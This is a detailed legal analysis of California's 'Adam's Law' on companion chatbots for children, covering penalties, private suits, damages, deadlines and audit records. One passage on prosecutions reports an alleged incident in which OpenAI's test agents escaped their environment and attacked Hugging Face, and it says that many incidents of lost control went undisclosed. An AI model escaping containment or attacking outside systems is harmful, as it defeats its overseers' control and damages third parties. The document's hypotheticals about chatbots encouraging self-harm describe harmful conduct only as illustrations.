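Under New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that has no reasonable protocol for suicidal users or fails to remind users that they are not talking to a human, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025). The money goes to suicide prevention programmes rather than the attorney general's office, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

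California's formula is much harsher than New York's on popular services. New York's maximum is $15,000 a day, so a violation there would have to last more than nine years to reach the $50 million that California could seek for one negligent violation affecting 10,000 children. New York's formula is harsher on very small services. If an app with 20 child users in each state broke the law for a full year, the maximum penalty would be about $5.5 million in New York, but $100,000 in California for one negligent violation, at $5,000 per child. New York's method also avoids disputes over who is affected, because a court only has to count days.

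Operators that serve both California and New York will soon face more requirements in New York. *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* (Silverstein, 2026) describes a second law there that restricts twelve categories of chatbot features, including flattery and claims to human emotion, for minors and for users who the operator has not established are adults.

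### How likely prosecutors are to sue

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, appears willing to sue a large AI company. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards.

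The suit rests on the UCL and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

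The case does not concern children, so it is only indirect evidence about Adam's Law. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The case is more useful as evidence of how quickly the state may sue. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, complaining that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. An operator that is slow to answer questions about its child safety record may therefore be sued before it has replied in full.

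The office also has relevant experience, since three of the lawyers on the OpenAI complaint, Nicklas Akers, Jon Worm and Adelina Acuña, are on the state's brief in the Johnson & Johnson case. Such suits can take many years. In Johnson & Johnson, the state investigated for several years before suing in 2016 and did not get its appeal ruling until 2022.

Bonta's public statements also point towards enforcement. In November 2025 he joined 35 other attorneys general in a letter urging Congress not to displace state AI laws. The letter described the risks of AI as especially serious for children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). After suing OpenAI, he said that such tools "must be developed and designed safely" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). At least eight other states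 had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, which adds some political pressure on California to act on chatbots.

The main reasons for doubt are money and staff. The Senate Committee on Appropriations could not say how many operators the bill would cover, though it cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. The committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), on the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, records that Bonta's Department of Justice expected costs of about $500,000 or less and could not absorb them. The department would also have to pay to defend a chatbot law in court, as the California Legislature noted of AB 2023, a similar bill. The enacted version of Adam's Law costs the department less than earlier drafts would have, because the department no longer has to write audit regulations or publish an annual report.

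Prosecutors have limited staff, so they will probably choose a few cases against well-known operators, or cases in which a child has died. They may also favour breaches that an investigator can check with a test account, such as a missing session limit or memory that is on by default. Many investigations may end in settlements, because even an unrealistic maximum penalty of several billion dollars gives a company a strong reason to negotiate.

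## Lawsuits by harmed children and their parents

Under section 21816(b), a child "who suffers an actual harm as a result of" a violation of any of the first five paragraphs of section 21812(d) may sue the operator without waiting for a prosecutor to act. A parent or guardian may sue on the child's behalf. The plaintiff must prove that she was a child, that the operator committed the violation, and that the violation caused her an actual harm.

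Unlike a prosecutor seeking a penalty, a plaintiff does not have to prove negligence or intent. If an unforeseeable software fault switched off the one-hour session limit, the operator would owe no penalty but might have to compensate a child harmed in the third hour of a session.

### Which children can sue

The plaintiff presumably needs to have been under 18 only at the time of the harm. A court would probably reject an operator's argument that a plaintiff who has since turned 18 is no longer a child, because that reading would end a 17-year-old's claim on her next birthday. In California, a parent, or another adult whom the court appoints, must conduct a minor's lawsuit for her, and a judge must approve any settlement.

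The plaintiff may not need to have used the chatbot. Section 21812(d) refers repeatedly to a "child user", whereas section 21816(b) refers only to a "child". Among other things, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child user to hurt other people or depicting "another individual" in sexual abuse material. A 13-year-old whose classmate used a companion chatbot to make a sexual deepfake of her could therefore argue that she is a child who suffered harm from a breach, although she never used it herself.

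Children who get into an adults-only service are in a weaker position to sue. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. An adults-only company must still check ages, but section 21812(d) binds only operators that permit child users, so a 15-year-old who slipped past a genuine age check would have no claim under section 21816(b). A company that knew thousands of children were using its chatbot and did nothing to remove them would find it harder to argue that it did not permit child users.

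The definition of an operator could also make it harder for children to sue services that skip age checks and promise to treat every user as a child. For most duties, the definition covers only an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined". A company that never determines ages could argue that it is bound only by section 21811, which families cannot enforce. A court would have good reason to avoid leaving these children without a private claim.

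### Which duties families can enforce

The act's official digest describes the private claim as covering any violation of the chapter, but the enacted section is narrower and prevails over the digest.

| Duty | Section | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Determine ages or protect everyone | 21811 | Prosecutors only |
| Assess and mitigate risks before release | 21812(a) | Prosecutors only |
| Publish a child safety policy or a description of age checks | 21812(b) and (c) | Prosecutors only |
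| Crisis protocol | 21812(d)(1) | Families and prosecutors |
| Usage reminders, clear disclosures and other safeguards | 21812(d)(2) | Families and prosecutors |
| Default settings and parental controls | 21812(d)(3) | Families and prosecutors |
| Notice that the child is dealing with AI | 21812(d)(4) | Families and prosecutors |
| Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour | 21812(d)(5) | Families and prosecutors |
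| Clear interface, tested with children and parents | 21812(d)(6) | Prosecutors only |
| Public channel for reporting incidents | 21812(d)(7) | Prosecutors only |
| Notice to a parent after death or serious self-harm, and preservation of chats | 21812.5 | Prosecutors only |
| Limits on data use, advertising and dark patterns | 21813 | Prosecutors only |
| Child safety audits | 21814 | Prosecutors only |

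Families cannot enforce the duties that most distinguish Adam's Law from other states' statutes. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators to conduct a comprehensive risk assessment for children and undergo independent child safety audits. If a chatbot harms a child, the parents can sue the operator for failing to provide a required protection, but not for failing to assess the chatbot's risks.

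Some of the duties that prosecutors enforce overlap with duties that families can enforce. In-chat advertising that breaks the rules in section 21813 is one of the 14 behaviours in section 21812(d)(5), so a family could sue an operator that took no reasonable measures to prevent it. Section 21812(d)(2) requires design features "reasonably related to identified child safety risks". If an operator found in its own assessment that its chatbot tended to isolate lonely children, but added no safeguard, a family could sue over that failure. This claim is harder to make if the operator never did an assessment, because the operator could say that it had identified no risks.

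Parents' right to sue over a failure to notify them is also limited. They can sue over violations of the crisis protocol, but it lets the operator offer a crisis line instead of notifying them. If an operator knows that a child has already seriously harmed herself because of its chatbot and does not notify her parents, it breaches section 21812.5, and only a prosecutor can sue over that. Senator Steve Padilla's office listed "parental notice" among the violations for which families could seek redress, which is accurate only for the crisis protocol.

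### How serious the harm must be

Adam's Law does not define "actual harm". Section 21816(b) sets a minimum for financial harm and another for emotional harm, but none for physical harm. A child who cuts her arm after a chatbot encourages her to could sue even if the wound needed only a bandage.

Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, so two siblings who each lost $700 cannot combine their losses to meet this condition. Because the provision refers to the amount "alleged", a family that claimed $1,400 in good faith but proved only $900 could argue that it met the condition when it filed the suit and should recover the $900.

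Families and operators are likely to argue over therapy bills. Eight sessions at $180 cost $1,440, which exceeds the financial minimum even if the child's distress was moderate. The operator would respond that the bills only measure emotional harm, so the family must show serious emotional distress. Otherwise, any family could avoid the higher threshold by paying for enough therapy. The operator might add that the parents paid the bills, but the claim belongs to the child. In ordinary injury suits, California courts generally treat a child's medical costs as the parents' loss, although a parent who sues on the child's behalf can usually let the child recover them.

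A court would probably start with California negligence law, which already uses the phrase "serious emotional distress." In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), doctors wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and told her to have her husband tested, and the marriage broke down. The California Supreme Court let the husband sue even though he had no physical injury. It held that distress is serious if a reasonable, normally constituted person would be unable to cope adequately with the mental stress of the situation.

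*Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992) limited the effect of *Molien*. A mother sued her obstetrician for her distress after her baby suffered brain damage during delivery. The court allowed the claim because she was the doctor's patient and he therefore owed her a duty, but stressed that there is no general duty to avoid causing people distress. The duty must come from the law, from a relationship or from something the defendant undertook to do. A child suing under Adam's Law can cite section 21812(d) as the source of the duty, so the dispute would mostly be about how severe her distress was.

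Later cases suggest the threshold is high. In *Wong v. Jing* (2010), a dentist sued over a hostile online review that had caused lost sleep, an upset stomach and general anxiety. The Court of Appeal held that this was not serious emotional distress. It also saw no real difference between "serious" distress and the "severe" distress that plaintiffs must prove when someone inflicts it on purpose. By that measure, a teenager would probably fail if she slept badly for two weeks after a chatbot insulted her, but would probably succeed if she developed a depressive illness and missed a term of school.

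Courts will have to adapt the test for children, because a normally constituted adult's ability to cope with rejection by a chatbot is a poor guide to how a 12-year-old would react. A court could borrow the phrase "a reasonable child" from Adam's Law, which uses it to define the harms that operators must assess. Even then, the test could work against children with existing depression or anxiety, who may be among the most likely to confide in a chatbot. An operator would argue that a typical child would have coped, and the child could reply that the crisis protocol exists to address conditions like hers.

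Adam's Law sets no minimum for physical harm, so lawyers will have a reason to describe distress in physical terms, such as weight loss, panic attacks or insomnia. The law revives a version of the distinction between physical and psychological injury, which the court in *Molien* thought too blurred to decide who could sue.

### Proving that the breach caused the harm

The harm must come from the violation, not just from the chatbot. Courts would probably apply California's usual test, which asks whether the breach was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The breach need not be the only cause, but it does not count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

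How hard causation is to prove depends on the duty. Suppose a service has no session limit, and a boy chats for three hours without a break. If, in the first twenty minutes, the chatbot encourages him to drink and he does so at once, the missing limit made no difference. If the encouragement comes in the third hour, the limit would have ended the session before then. In both cases, the family would have an easier causal argument under section 21812(d)(5), but it would have to show that the operator's precautions were unreasonable.

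Claims over a missed crisis referral are harder to prove, because the family must show that a referral would probably have helped. An operator might point out that the child already had a therapist's number and did not call it. The family might answer with evidence that the child usually followed the chatbot's suggestions. These disputes will often require testimony from psychologists, and the cost could deter families with smaller claims.

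When a child dies by suicide, defendants have traditionally argued that the death was the child's own act and broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the Court of Appeal accepted this argument for negligence, except where the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. The argument should be weaker under Adam's Law because one purpose of the crisis protocol is to stop chatbots from promoting suicide. It would be odd for a suicide to excuse an operator that lacked the protocol meant to prevent it.

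### What a family can recover

A successful plaintiff may obtain actual damages, reasonable attorney's fees and costs, an injunction or declaration, and "any other relief the court deems proper". Actual damages can include medical costs and compensation for suffering, but Adam's Law sets no fixed sum like the $1,000 available under SB 243.

The injunction may be more useful than it first appears, because a harmed child could seek one under Adam's Law and a district attorney apparently could not. The child might have to show that the problem was likely to continue, which would be difficult if the operator had already fixed it.

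Punitive damages are the most important remedy the statute omits. The April version of the bill would have let children seek them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026). A lawyer might argue that "any other relief" still includes them, but a court would be reluctant to read such a general phrase as restoring a remedy that the Legislature had expressly removed.

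A better argument relies on Civil Code section 3294, the state's general provision on punitive damages. It allows them for breach of any obligation that does not arise from a contract, if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. In *Commodore Home Systems v. Superior Court* (1982), the California Supreme Court allowed punitive damages in suits under the state's employment discrimination law, which did not mention them. The court reasoned that when a statute creates a right to sue, the usual remedies are available unless the Legislature intended otherwise. An operator would cite the deletion as proof that the Legislature did. The family could reply that the Legislature only removed words that section 3294 made unnecessary. The operator seems to have the stronger case, but the family could avoid the problem by adding a negligence claim and seeking punitive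 damages on that claim.

The phrase "any other relief" might still allow a judge to order an operator to refund a subscription, delete a profile that it built from a child's conversations, or pay for an outside monitor. It is very unlikely to allow an award of a fixed sum without proof of loss, since the judge would in effect be inventing statutory damages.

### Why attorney's fees matter

In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, and injury lawyers usually take a share of what the client recovers. Suppose a child could recover $60,000 for her distress, and her lawyer must spend 300 hours proving it. A 25% share would be $15,000, or $50 an hour, and few lawyers would take the case. Under Adam's Law the court could instead order the operator to pay for the 300 hours, or $150,000 at $500 an hour. Gonzalez writes that fee-shifting may make individual claims more attractive to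 plaintiffs' lawyers even without fixed damages.

Only the child's side can recover lawyers' fees under this section, though an operator that wins could normally claim ordinary court costs.

Two features of California procedure reduce the benefit. A plaintiff generally cannot recover what she pays her own expert witnesses, and these cases will often need a psychologist and someone who understands how the chatbot works. Judges may also refuse fees when a plaintiff wins an amount she could have sought through California's simpler procedure for claims of up to $35,000. In *Chavez v. City of Los Angeles* (2010), a police officer won $11,500 under the state's employment discrimination law, and his lawyer asked for about $871,000 in fees. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to award no fees. A family with a $15,000 claim would be wise to use the simpler procedure, although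 it also limits the evidence that each side can demand from the other.

### A claim that succeeds and one that fails

Suppose a 14-year-old girl starts using a companion app in October 2027. The operator allows teenagers but has set no time limits and has never tested how its chatbot talks about food. She chats for four hours most evenings. The chatbot congratulates her for skipping meals and suggests lower and lower calorie targets, usually late in the evening. In January a hospital admits her with a dangerously slow heart rate, and her treatment costs $46,000.

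Her claim should meet every requirement. The operator breached the rule on default limits and took no measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging disordered eating. Her harm is physical, so she does not need to satisfy either threshold. The operator will probably argue that she was already dieting when she installed the app, but that would not defeat the claim if the chatbot's encouragement was a substantial factor in making her ill. She could recover the $46,000, compensation for her suffering, and her lawyers' fees.

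Suppose another chatbot tells a 15-year-old boy every day that his songs are works of genius. The operator has no measures against excessive flattery. The boy pays $60 for a place in a talent show, performs badly and feels humiliated for a week. The operator has breached section 21812(d)(5), and the breach may well have led to his embarrassment. But he cannot recover anything under Adam's Law, because $60 is far below the financial threshold and a week of humiliation is not serious emotional distress. A prosecutor could still seek up to $5,000 for him as an affected child if the violation was negligent.

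But if he had spent $1,300 on studio time because the chatbot told him that record companies would want his work, he could sue for that purely financial loss because it exceeds $1,000. The parties would then argue about causation, since many 15-year-olds overestimate their songs without a chatbot's encouragement.

### When the child has died

Section 21816(b) lets a parent act "on behalf of that child" but does not mention death, so an operator could argue that nobody can act on behalf of a child who has died. California's survival statute defeats most of that argument. Unless another statute provides otherwise, a person's right to sue passes at death to the estate or, if there is no personal representative, to the heirs. For a child with no spouse or children, the heirs are normally the parents. The law is also named after a boy who died, so it would be strange if it protected operators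 from claims when a child died.

Parents can usually bring a separate wrongful death claim for their own loss. The two claims compensate for different things.

| | Survival claim | Wrongful death claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss | The child's, before death | The parents' |
| What it covers | Medical costs and other losses before death, and pain and suffering if the family sues before 2030 | Loss of the child's companionship and support, and funeral costs, but not grief |
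| Punitive damages | Possible if the child could have sought them | Generally unavailable |
| Fees under Adam's Law | Probably available | Doubtful |

The survival claim fits Adam's Law more easily because it is the child's own claim, which the parents continue. But it pays nothing for the years of life the child lost. If she died minutes after a conversation, her losses before death might be small, and the parents might struggle to show that she suffered any harm before she died. Compensation for her pain and suffering also depends on a temporary rule that began in 2022 and was extended by the Legislature in 2025 to suits filed before 2030. Without another extension, the rule would cover only the first two and a half years of the duties in section 21812.

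The wrongful death claim is likely to be larger in most cases. It requires a "wrongful act or neglect", and the parents would argue that a breach of section 21812(d) qualifies. But the claim arises under the wrongful death statute, which does not provide for attorney's fees. Adam's Law allows fees in an action for a child's harm, and a court may decide that this provision does not cover the parents' own loss.

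Parents have no claim under section 21816(b) for their own shock, even if they found the child. They could sue for negligence, but California generally requires a bystander to have been present when the injury happened and understood it was happening. A parent who read the chat logs the next morning would not usually qualify.

### How long families have

Adam's Law sets no deadline for private suits. California allows three years for a claim that a statute creates and two years for a personal injury. In *Gatto v. County of Sonoma* (2002), the Court of Appeal chose between such periods by asking whether the right came from the statute alone or derived from older judge-made law. A claim over the one-hour session limit has no older equivalent, so three years seems right. A claim that an operator carelessly let its chatbot encourage self-harm resembles ordinary negligence, so the two-year period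 might apply.

The limitations period for a child's claim does not run until she turns 18. If the girl with the eating disorder turned 14 in June 2027, she would turn 18 in June 2031 and could sue until June 2033 or June 2034. Operators may therefore face claims about conversations from many years earlier.

That pause may not extend parents' deadlines after a child dies. A wrongful death claim belongs to the parents, who generally have two years from the death to file it. They can file the survival claim until six months after the death or until the deadline the child would have had if she had lived, whichever is later. It is unclear whether the pause for childhood extends that second deadline, so a careful lawyer would file both claims within two years.

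### Why class actions would be difficult

A class action lets one plaintiff sue for many people with similar claims. It works best when a court can decide the main questions once for everyone. A court could decide once whether an operator installed a session limit, but it would have to decide separately for each child whether the child suffered serious emotional distress and whether the missing limit caused it. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (1974), the California Supreme Court rejected a class action by property owners near a noisy airport because each owner's right to recover depended on facts about a particular property. An operator would argue that each child's right to recover similarly depends on facts about that child.

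The lack of statutory damages also makes class actions harder. A court could multiply a fixed sum by the number of class members, but under Adam's Law it would have to value each child's harm separately. The financial threshold applies per child, so ten thousand children who each spent $40 on virtual gifts to keep a chatbot acting affectionate would have no claim, despite losing $400,000 between them. They could not sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because section 21816(c) bars private suits under that law. A class of children who each spent more than $1,000 on such gifts would have a better chance, but it would probably be small.

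Operators may also rely on terms of service that require users to resolve disputes in private arbitration and give up class actions. Children have some protection because California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. An operator might respond that a teenager cannot keep using the service while rejecting its terms.

Lawyers are therefore more likely to bring many individual suits, which California courts can assign to one judge for joint preparation. A single child could also seek an injunction that changes the chatbot for everyone. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that stopped a customer from seeking an injunction to protect the public under the state's consumer laws. A child could reasonably argue that the same rule should apply to injunctions under Adam's Law.

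### How law firms describe the risk

Law firms that advise companies present the private claim as a serious development. Gonzalez calls it significant but "not unlimited", and notes that AB 1709, the social media law Newsom signed the same day, leaves enforcement entirely to public officials. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes "fluctuating litigation risk", because the Legislature created this claim in the same session that it removed a private claim over certain kinds of online tracking. Among the bills the firm reviewed, only Adam's Law gave individuals a new right to sue.

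Some of the stronger warnings about chatbot lawsuits concern SB 243 and only partly apply to Adam's Law. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) identified SB 243 as the first chatbot law with an express private right of action and noted that it allows actual or statutory damages. Crowell's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, written before SB 243 became law, warned of "significant damages". A company that read those alerts and expected to owe $1,000 for every violation of Adam's Law would overestimate its exposure to claims by minors.

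These firms sell compliance advice, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. Crowell's list of recommended actions included contacting Crowell to assess exposure. Even so, the firms' descriptions of the private claim largely match the enacted text. "Significant" could mean many small suits or a few very large ones, and the thresholds make the second much more likely. Under section 21816(b), an operator faces little risk of suits from parents if its chatbot only annoys or flatters their children, however many are affected, but it could owe millions of dollars if the chatbot contributes to one child's permanent injury.

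## Records and audits as evidence

A family or prosecutor suing an operator will often have to prove what the company knew about its chatbot and what precautions it took. Outsiders can test a chatbot, but they cannot see the operator's own tests or internal debates about whether to fix a problem. Adam's Law requires operators to put much of this in writing. It has few provisions on how the documents may be used in court, so California's ordinary rules of evidence mostly govern their use. No court has yet applied those rules to these records.

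### The risk assessment

The risk assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and explain the operator's methods. The operator must cite the public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) and research it consulted. It must also describe any other tests and any child safety experts who helped develop them. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that decision. The operator must also keep a record of the steps it takes to mitigate each risk.

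The definitions make this document useful to plaintiffs. A "child safety risk" is a reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm, so an operator that lists a danger as one comes close to conceding that the harm was foreseeable. A plaintiff in a negligence suit normally has to prove foreseeability. The operator could still say that it thought the danger was remote and listed it out of caution.

An operator may therefore want to test very little, and the statute leaves some room for this because it sets no minimum number of tests. But the assessment must be comprehensive, and a prosecutor can seek penalties if it is not. An operator that never tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal children would also struggle to persuade a jury that its precautions were reasonable.

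Operators must do an assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, so a chatbot that was already on the market on 1 July 2027 seems to need none until its next substantial modification. Any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance counts as one, so most popular products will probably need an assessment within months.

### Safety policies and complaints

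Families can read the child safety policy before they sue, because the operator must publish it. Adam's Law does not let them sue over an inaccurate policy, but they can compare the policy with the company's internal records. Suppose an operator states in its policy that its chatbot refers every child who mentions self-harm to a crisis line, but one referral in six fails in the operator's own tests. A parent who allowed the app because of the policy might add a claim for misrepresentation, and a prosecutor could allege a deceptive practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Operators will probably write vague policies in response, since the statute requires only a high-level description.

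Complaints can help establish when an operator learned of a problem. A teacher who sees that a chatbot has praised a pupil's fasting can report it through the public channel that section 21812(d)(7) requires. If she does so in March, the operator cannot credibly claim it first heard of the problem in June. The Attorney General will also start collecting complaints in 2028 at the latest.

Adam's Law does not require operators to investigate or publish these complaints. The June 2026 draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have let people read the reports that others had submitted to an operator. The enacted version omits this, so a family will usually have to sue to find out whether other parents complained.

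An operator's monitoring software can also produce evidence of what the operator knew. The committee describes how OpenAI banned a user's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert Canadian police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Adam's Law would not have covered her, because she was 18 and lived outside California. But if a Californian child's account were flagged in a similar way, the child's family could use the date of the flag to show when the operator had been warned.

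### Chats after a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 requires operators to tell parents about a death or serious self-harm linked to a chatbot, and to preserve chats. Once an operator knows of such an event, it must keep, for at least three years and in an exportable form, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. It may not delete the child's account while the account is associated with a preserved record.

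An operator must also preserve chats if it has given notice of a credible and imminent threat under its crisis protocol. But an operator that offers the child a crisis line instead has arguably given no notice, so it may not have to preserve the chats unless it learns that the child later hurt herself.

Parents can remove doubt about what the operator knows by writing to it. They should also ask it to keep all of the child's conversations, not only those that indicate a risk of self-harm, because months of romantic role-play could also matter to the case. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence anyway, and a letter from the family makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected one.

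The three-year minimum is much shorter than the time a child has to sue. If a girl turned 13 in June 2027 and seriously harmed herself that August, she could sue until at least June 2034, but the operator might be free to delete the chats in August 2030. A family that is unsure about suing therefore has reason to get copies early. Section 21812.5 preserves parents' right to request a child's personal information under California's privacy law, subject to federal limits, and they can make the request without suing.

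Families cannot enforce section 21812.5, and they probably have no separate claim if an operator destroys chats it should have kept. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff sue an opponent separately for destroying evidence. The court pointed to other remedies, such as telling the jury that it may infer the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it.

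The June draft could have left families with far less evidence, because its default setting for children would have permanently deleted conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them.

### What the audit produces

A chatbot released after 1 January 2029, the first audit deadline, needs a child safety audit before release. It then needs another every two years, and one before any substantial modification that the operator's own risk assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Operators will want to avoid the cost and delay of extra audits, so a plaintiff's lawyer should look closely at any assessment made shortly before a release that found no increase in risk.

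Companies that earn less than $500 million a year are exempt from audits until 2032. This probably includes many companies that make only companion apps, so a child harmed by one of their chatbots in 2030 is unlikely to have an audit report to rely on. The statute does not say when these companies must complete their first audit after the exemption ends. They may need one ready on 1 January 2032, because the ordinary deadline will already have passed.

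In the report, the auditor must describe the operator's policies for each requirement, the steps it took against identified risks, and how it tested them. The auditor must also explain any material departures from the law and assess the operator's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them. Different people may see different versions of the results.

| Document | Who receives it | Deadline | Contents |
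|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for the state | Attorney General | 30 business days after the operator receives the audit | Findings on all the subjects above; an officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury |
| Public summary | Anyone, on the operator's website | 90 days after the operator receives the report | High-level results |
| Full report | Attorney General, on request "for cause" | 30 business days after the request | Everything except reasonable redactions for trade secrets and individual privacy |

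Adam's Law does not define "for cause", but a series of similar complaints or a worrying summary would presumably be enough. District attorneys and city attorneys have no equivalent right to request the report. The Attorney General may use it for enforcement, but the enacted text omits a clause from an earlier version that expressly allowed the office to share reports with other prosecutors.

### Which version of the audit section applies

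The second version of section 21814 applies only if AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records it as Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes.

AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a non-urgency California bill signed in September. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, marked the bill as non-urgent. Had it later become an urgency bill, it would have taken effect immediately. Either date meets the condition, so the second version of section 21814 applies.

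A California statute can take effect before the duties in it begin. A court would therefore almost certainly reject an operator's argument that AB 1405 does not take effect until 2029, when its main duties begin. If that argument were right, neither version of section 21814 would apply and operators would need no audits.

The first version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version omits this requirement, though the act's official digest still mentions it. It also leaves out detailed rules on auditors' independence, because AB 1405 has its own. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its independence. It must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. Its report must also describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency,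 which could give a plaintiff a list of precautions the operator failed to take.

These rules may not apply to the first round of audits. AB 1405 imposes them only on registered auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, and the first child safety audits are due by the same day. Unless the registry opens early, any auditor working in 2028 will be unregistered, and Adam's Law itself requires only that the auditor be an independent third party. A family could use this to question a favourable audit from 2028.

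Auditors also lack settled standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed AB 1405, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international AI standards were still developing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the new laws, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined standard. Without one, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

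### Whether families can obtain the records

Families can probably obtain an operator's risk assessment and audit report through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. California allows broad discovery of relevant material unless a privilege protects it. Families cannot sue over a missing audit, but an audit may still be relevant to whether the operator had an adequate crisis protocol.

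The operator's main objection would rest on section 21814(e), which makes a report "submitted to the Attorney General" confidential "notwithstanding any other law". The operator could argue that once the state has requested a report, every copy is confidential. That reading would be odd, because an Attorney General investigation would then make it harder for injured children to prove their cases.

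The clause is better read as covering only the state's copy. In GovBuddy's text of the act, the Legislature justifies the clause as a limit on public access to official records and does not mention lawsuits between private parties. The act requires the operator to keep its own unredacted copy while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterward. Even if the clause covered that copy, a judge could order the operator to disclose it to the family's lawyers and forbid them to publish it.

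The summary that every audited operator sends to the state may be easier to obtain than the report. The confidentiality clause mentions the report but not the summary, so a parent or journalist could file a public records request for the summary. The Attorney General might refuse on other grounds, such as an open investigation or the operator's trade secrets.

Operators may also claim that they need secrecy to examine their own products honestly. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an employment discrimination case, the Court of Appeal refused to recognise a privilege for a company's critical analysis of itself, because only the Legislature can create privileges in California. Having lawyers supervise the risk assessment would probably not protect it either, since the operator has to prepare the document whether or not it wants legal advice. A separate letter from a lawyer about the operator's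 potential liability would normally be privileged.

A family that obtains a document may still be unable to show it to a jury. The risk assessment is the operator's own statement, so the family can generally use it against the operator. An outside auditor writes the audit report, so if the family offers it to prove that a defect existed, the operator could object that it is hearsay. The family could still use the report to show that the operator had received a warning, and could call the auditor as a witness.

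### How records can prove or disprove fault

A written record of a risk that the operator did not mitigate is strong evidence of negligence, especially if the operator also recorded a cheap solution. Intent triples the maximum civil penalty, but the record is weaker evidence of intent if courts require the operator to have known that it was breaking the law. The records would then need to show that a manager knew the law required a safeguard and released the chatbot without it. Because the audit has to cover the senior staff responsible for internal controls, it could also help identify who made that decision.

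Good records can help an operator just as much. Several duties require only reasonable measures, so an operator that tested a safeguard, consulted specialists and corrected the failures it found could show a jury that its precautions were reasonable despite one harmful conversation. Records made before the injury would be more persuasive than explanations prepared for trial.

But a favourable audit does not give the operator immunity. A 2025 draft of SB 813, a separate bill on independent assessments of AI, would have required courts to presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless a plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). Adam's Law contains no such presumption, so a jury could accept an audit's conclusions and still find the operator negligent.

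### One risk from assessment to trial

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue prepares to release a new chatbot for teenagers in November 2027. Its staff run 400 test conversations in which a simulated 15-year-old mentions self-harm after a long chat. The chatbot fails to refer the user to a crisis service in 72 of them, or 18%. The company records the problem in its risk assessment. An engineer proposes checking every message for signs of self-harm, but a manager postpones the change to avoid delaying the release.

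In October 2028 an auditor finds that the company has still done nothing about the problem. The company sends the Attorney General a summary that includes this finding. In its public summary, the company says only that crisis referrals could be more consistent.

In January 2029 a 15-year-old girl tells the chatbot, near the end of an hour-long session, that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot does not mention a crisis service. She injures herself that night, and her hospital treatment costs $38,000. Her parents request her chats and then sue over the crisis protocol.

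In discovery, the family obtains the risk assessment, the engineer's proposal, the manager's reply and the audit report. The assessment shows that the company foresaw this kind of failure. The proposal shows that it had a possible solution more than a year before the injury, and the audit report shows that it received another warning three months before it. If the company adds the message check after the injury, California's rules of evidence would generally bar the family from using that change to prove negligence, but the family could still use the earlier proposal.

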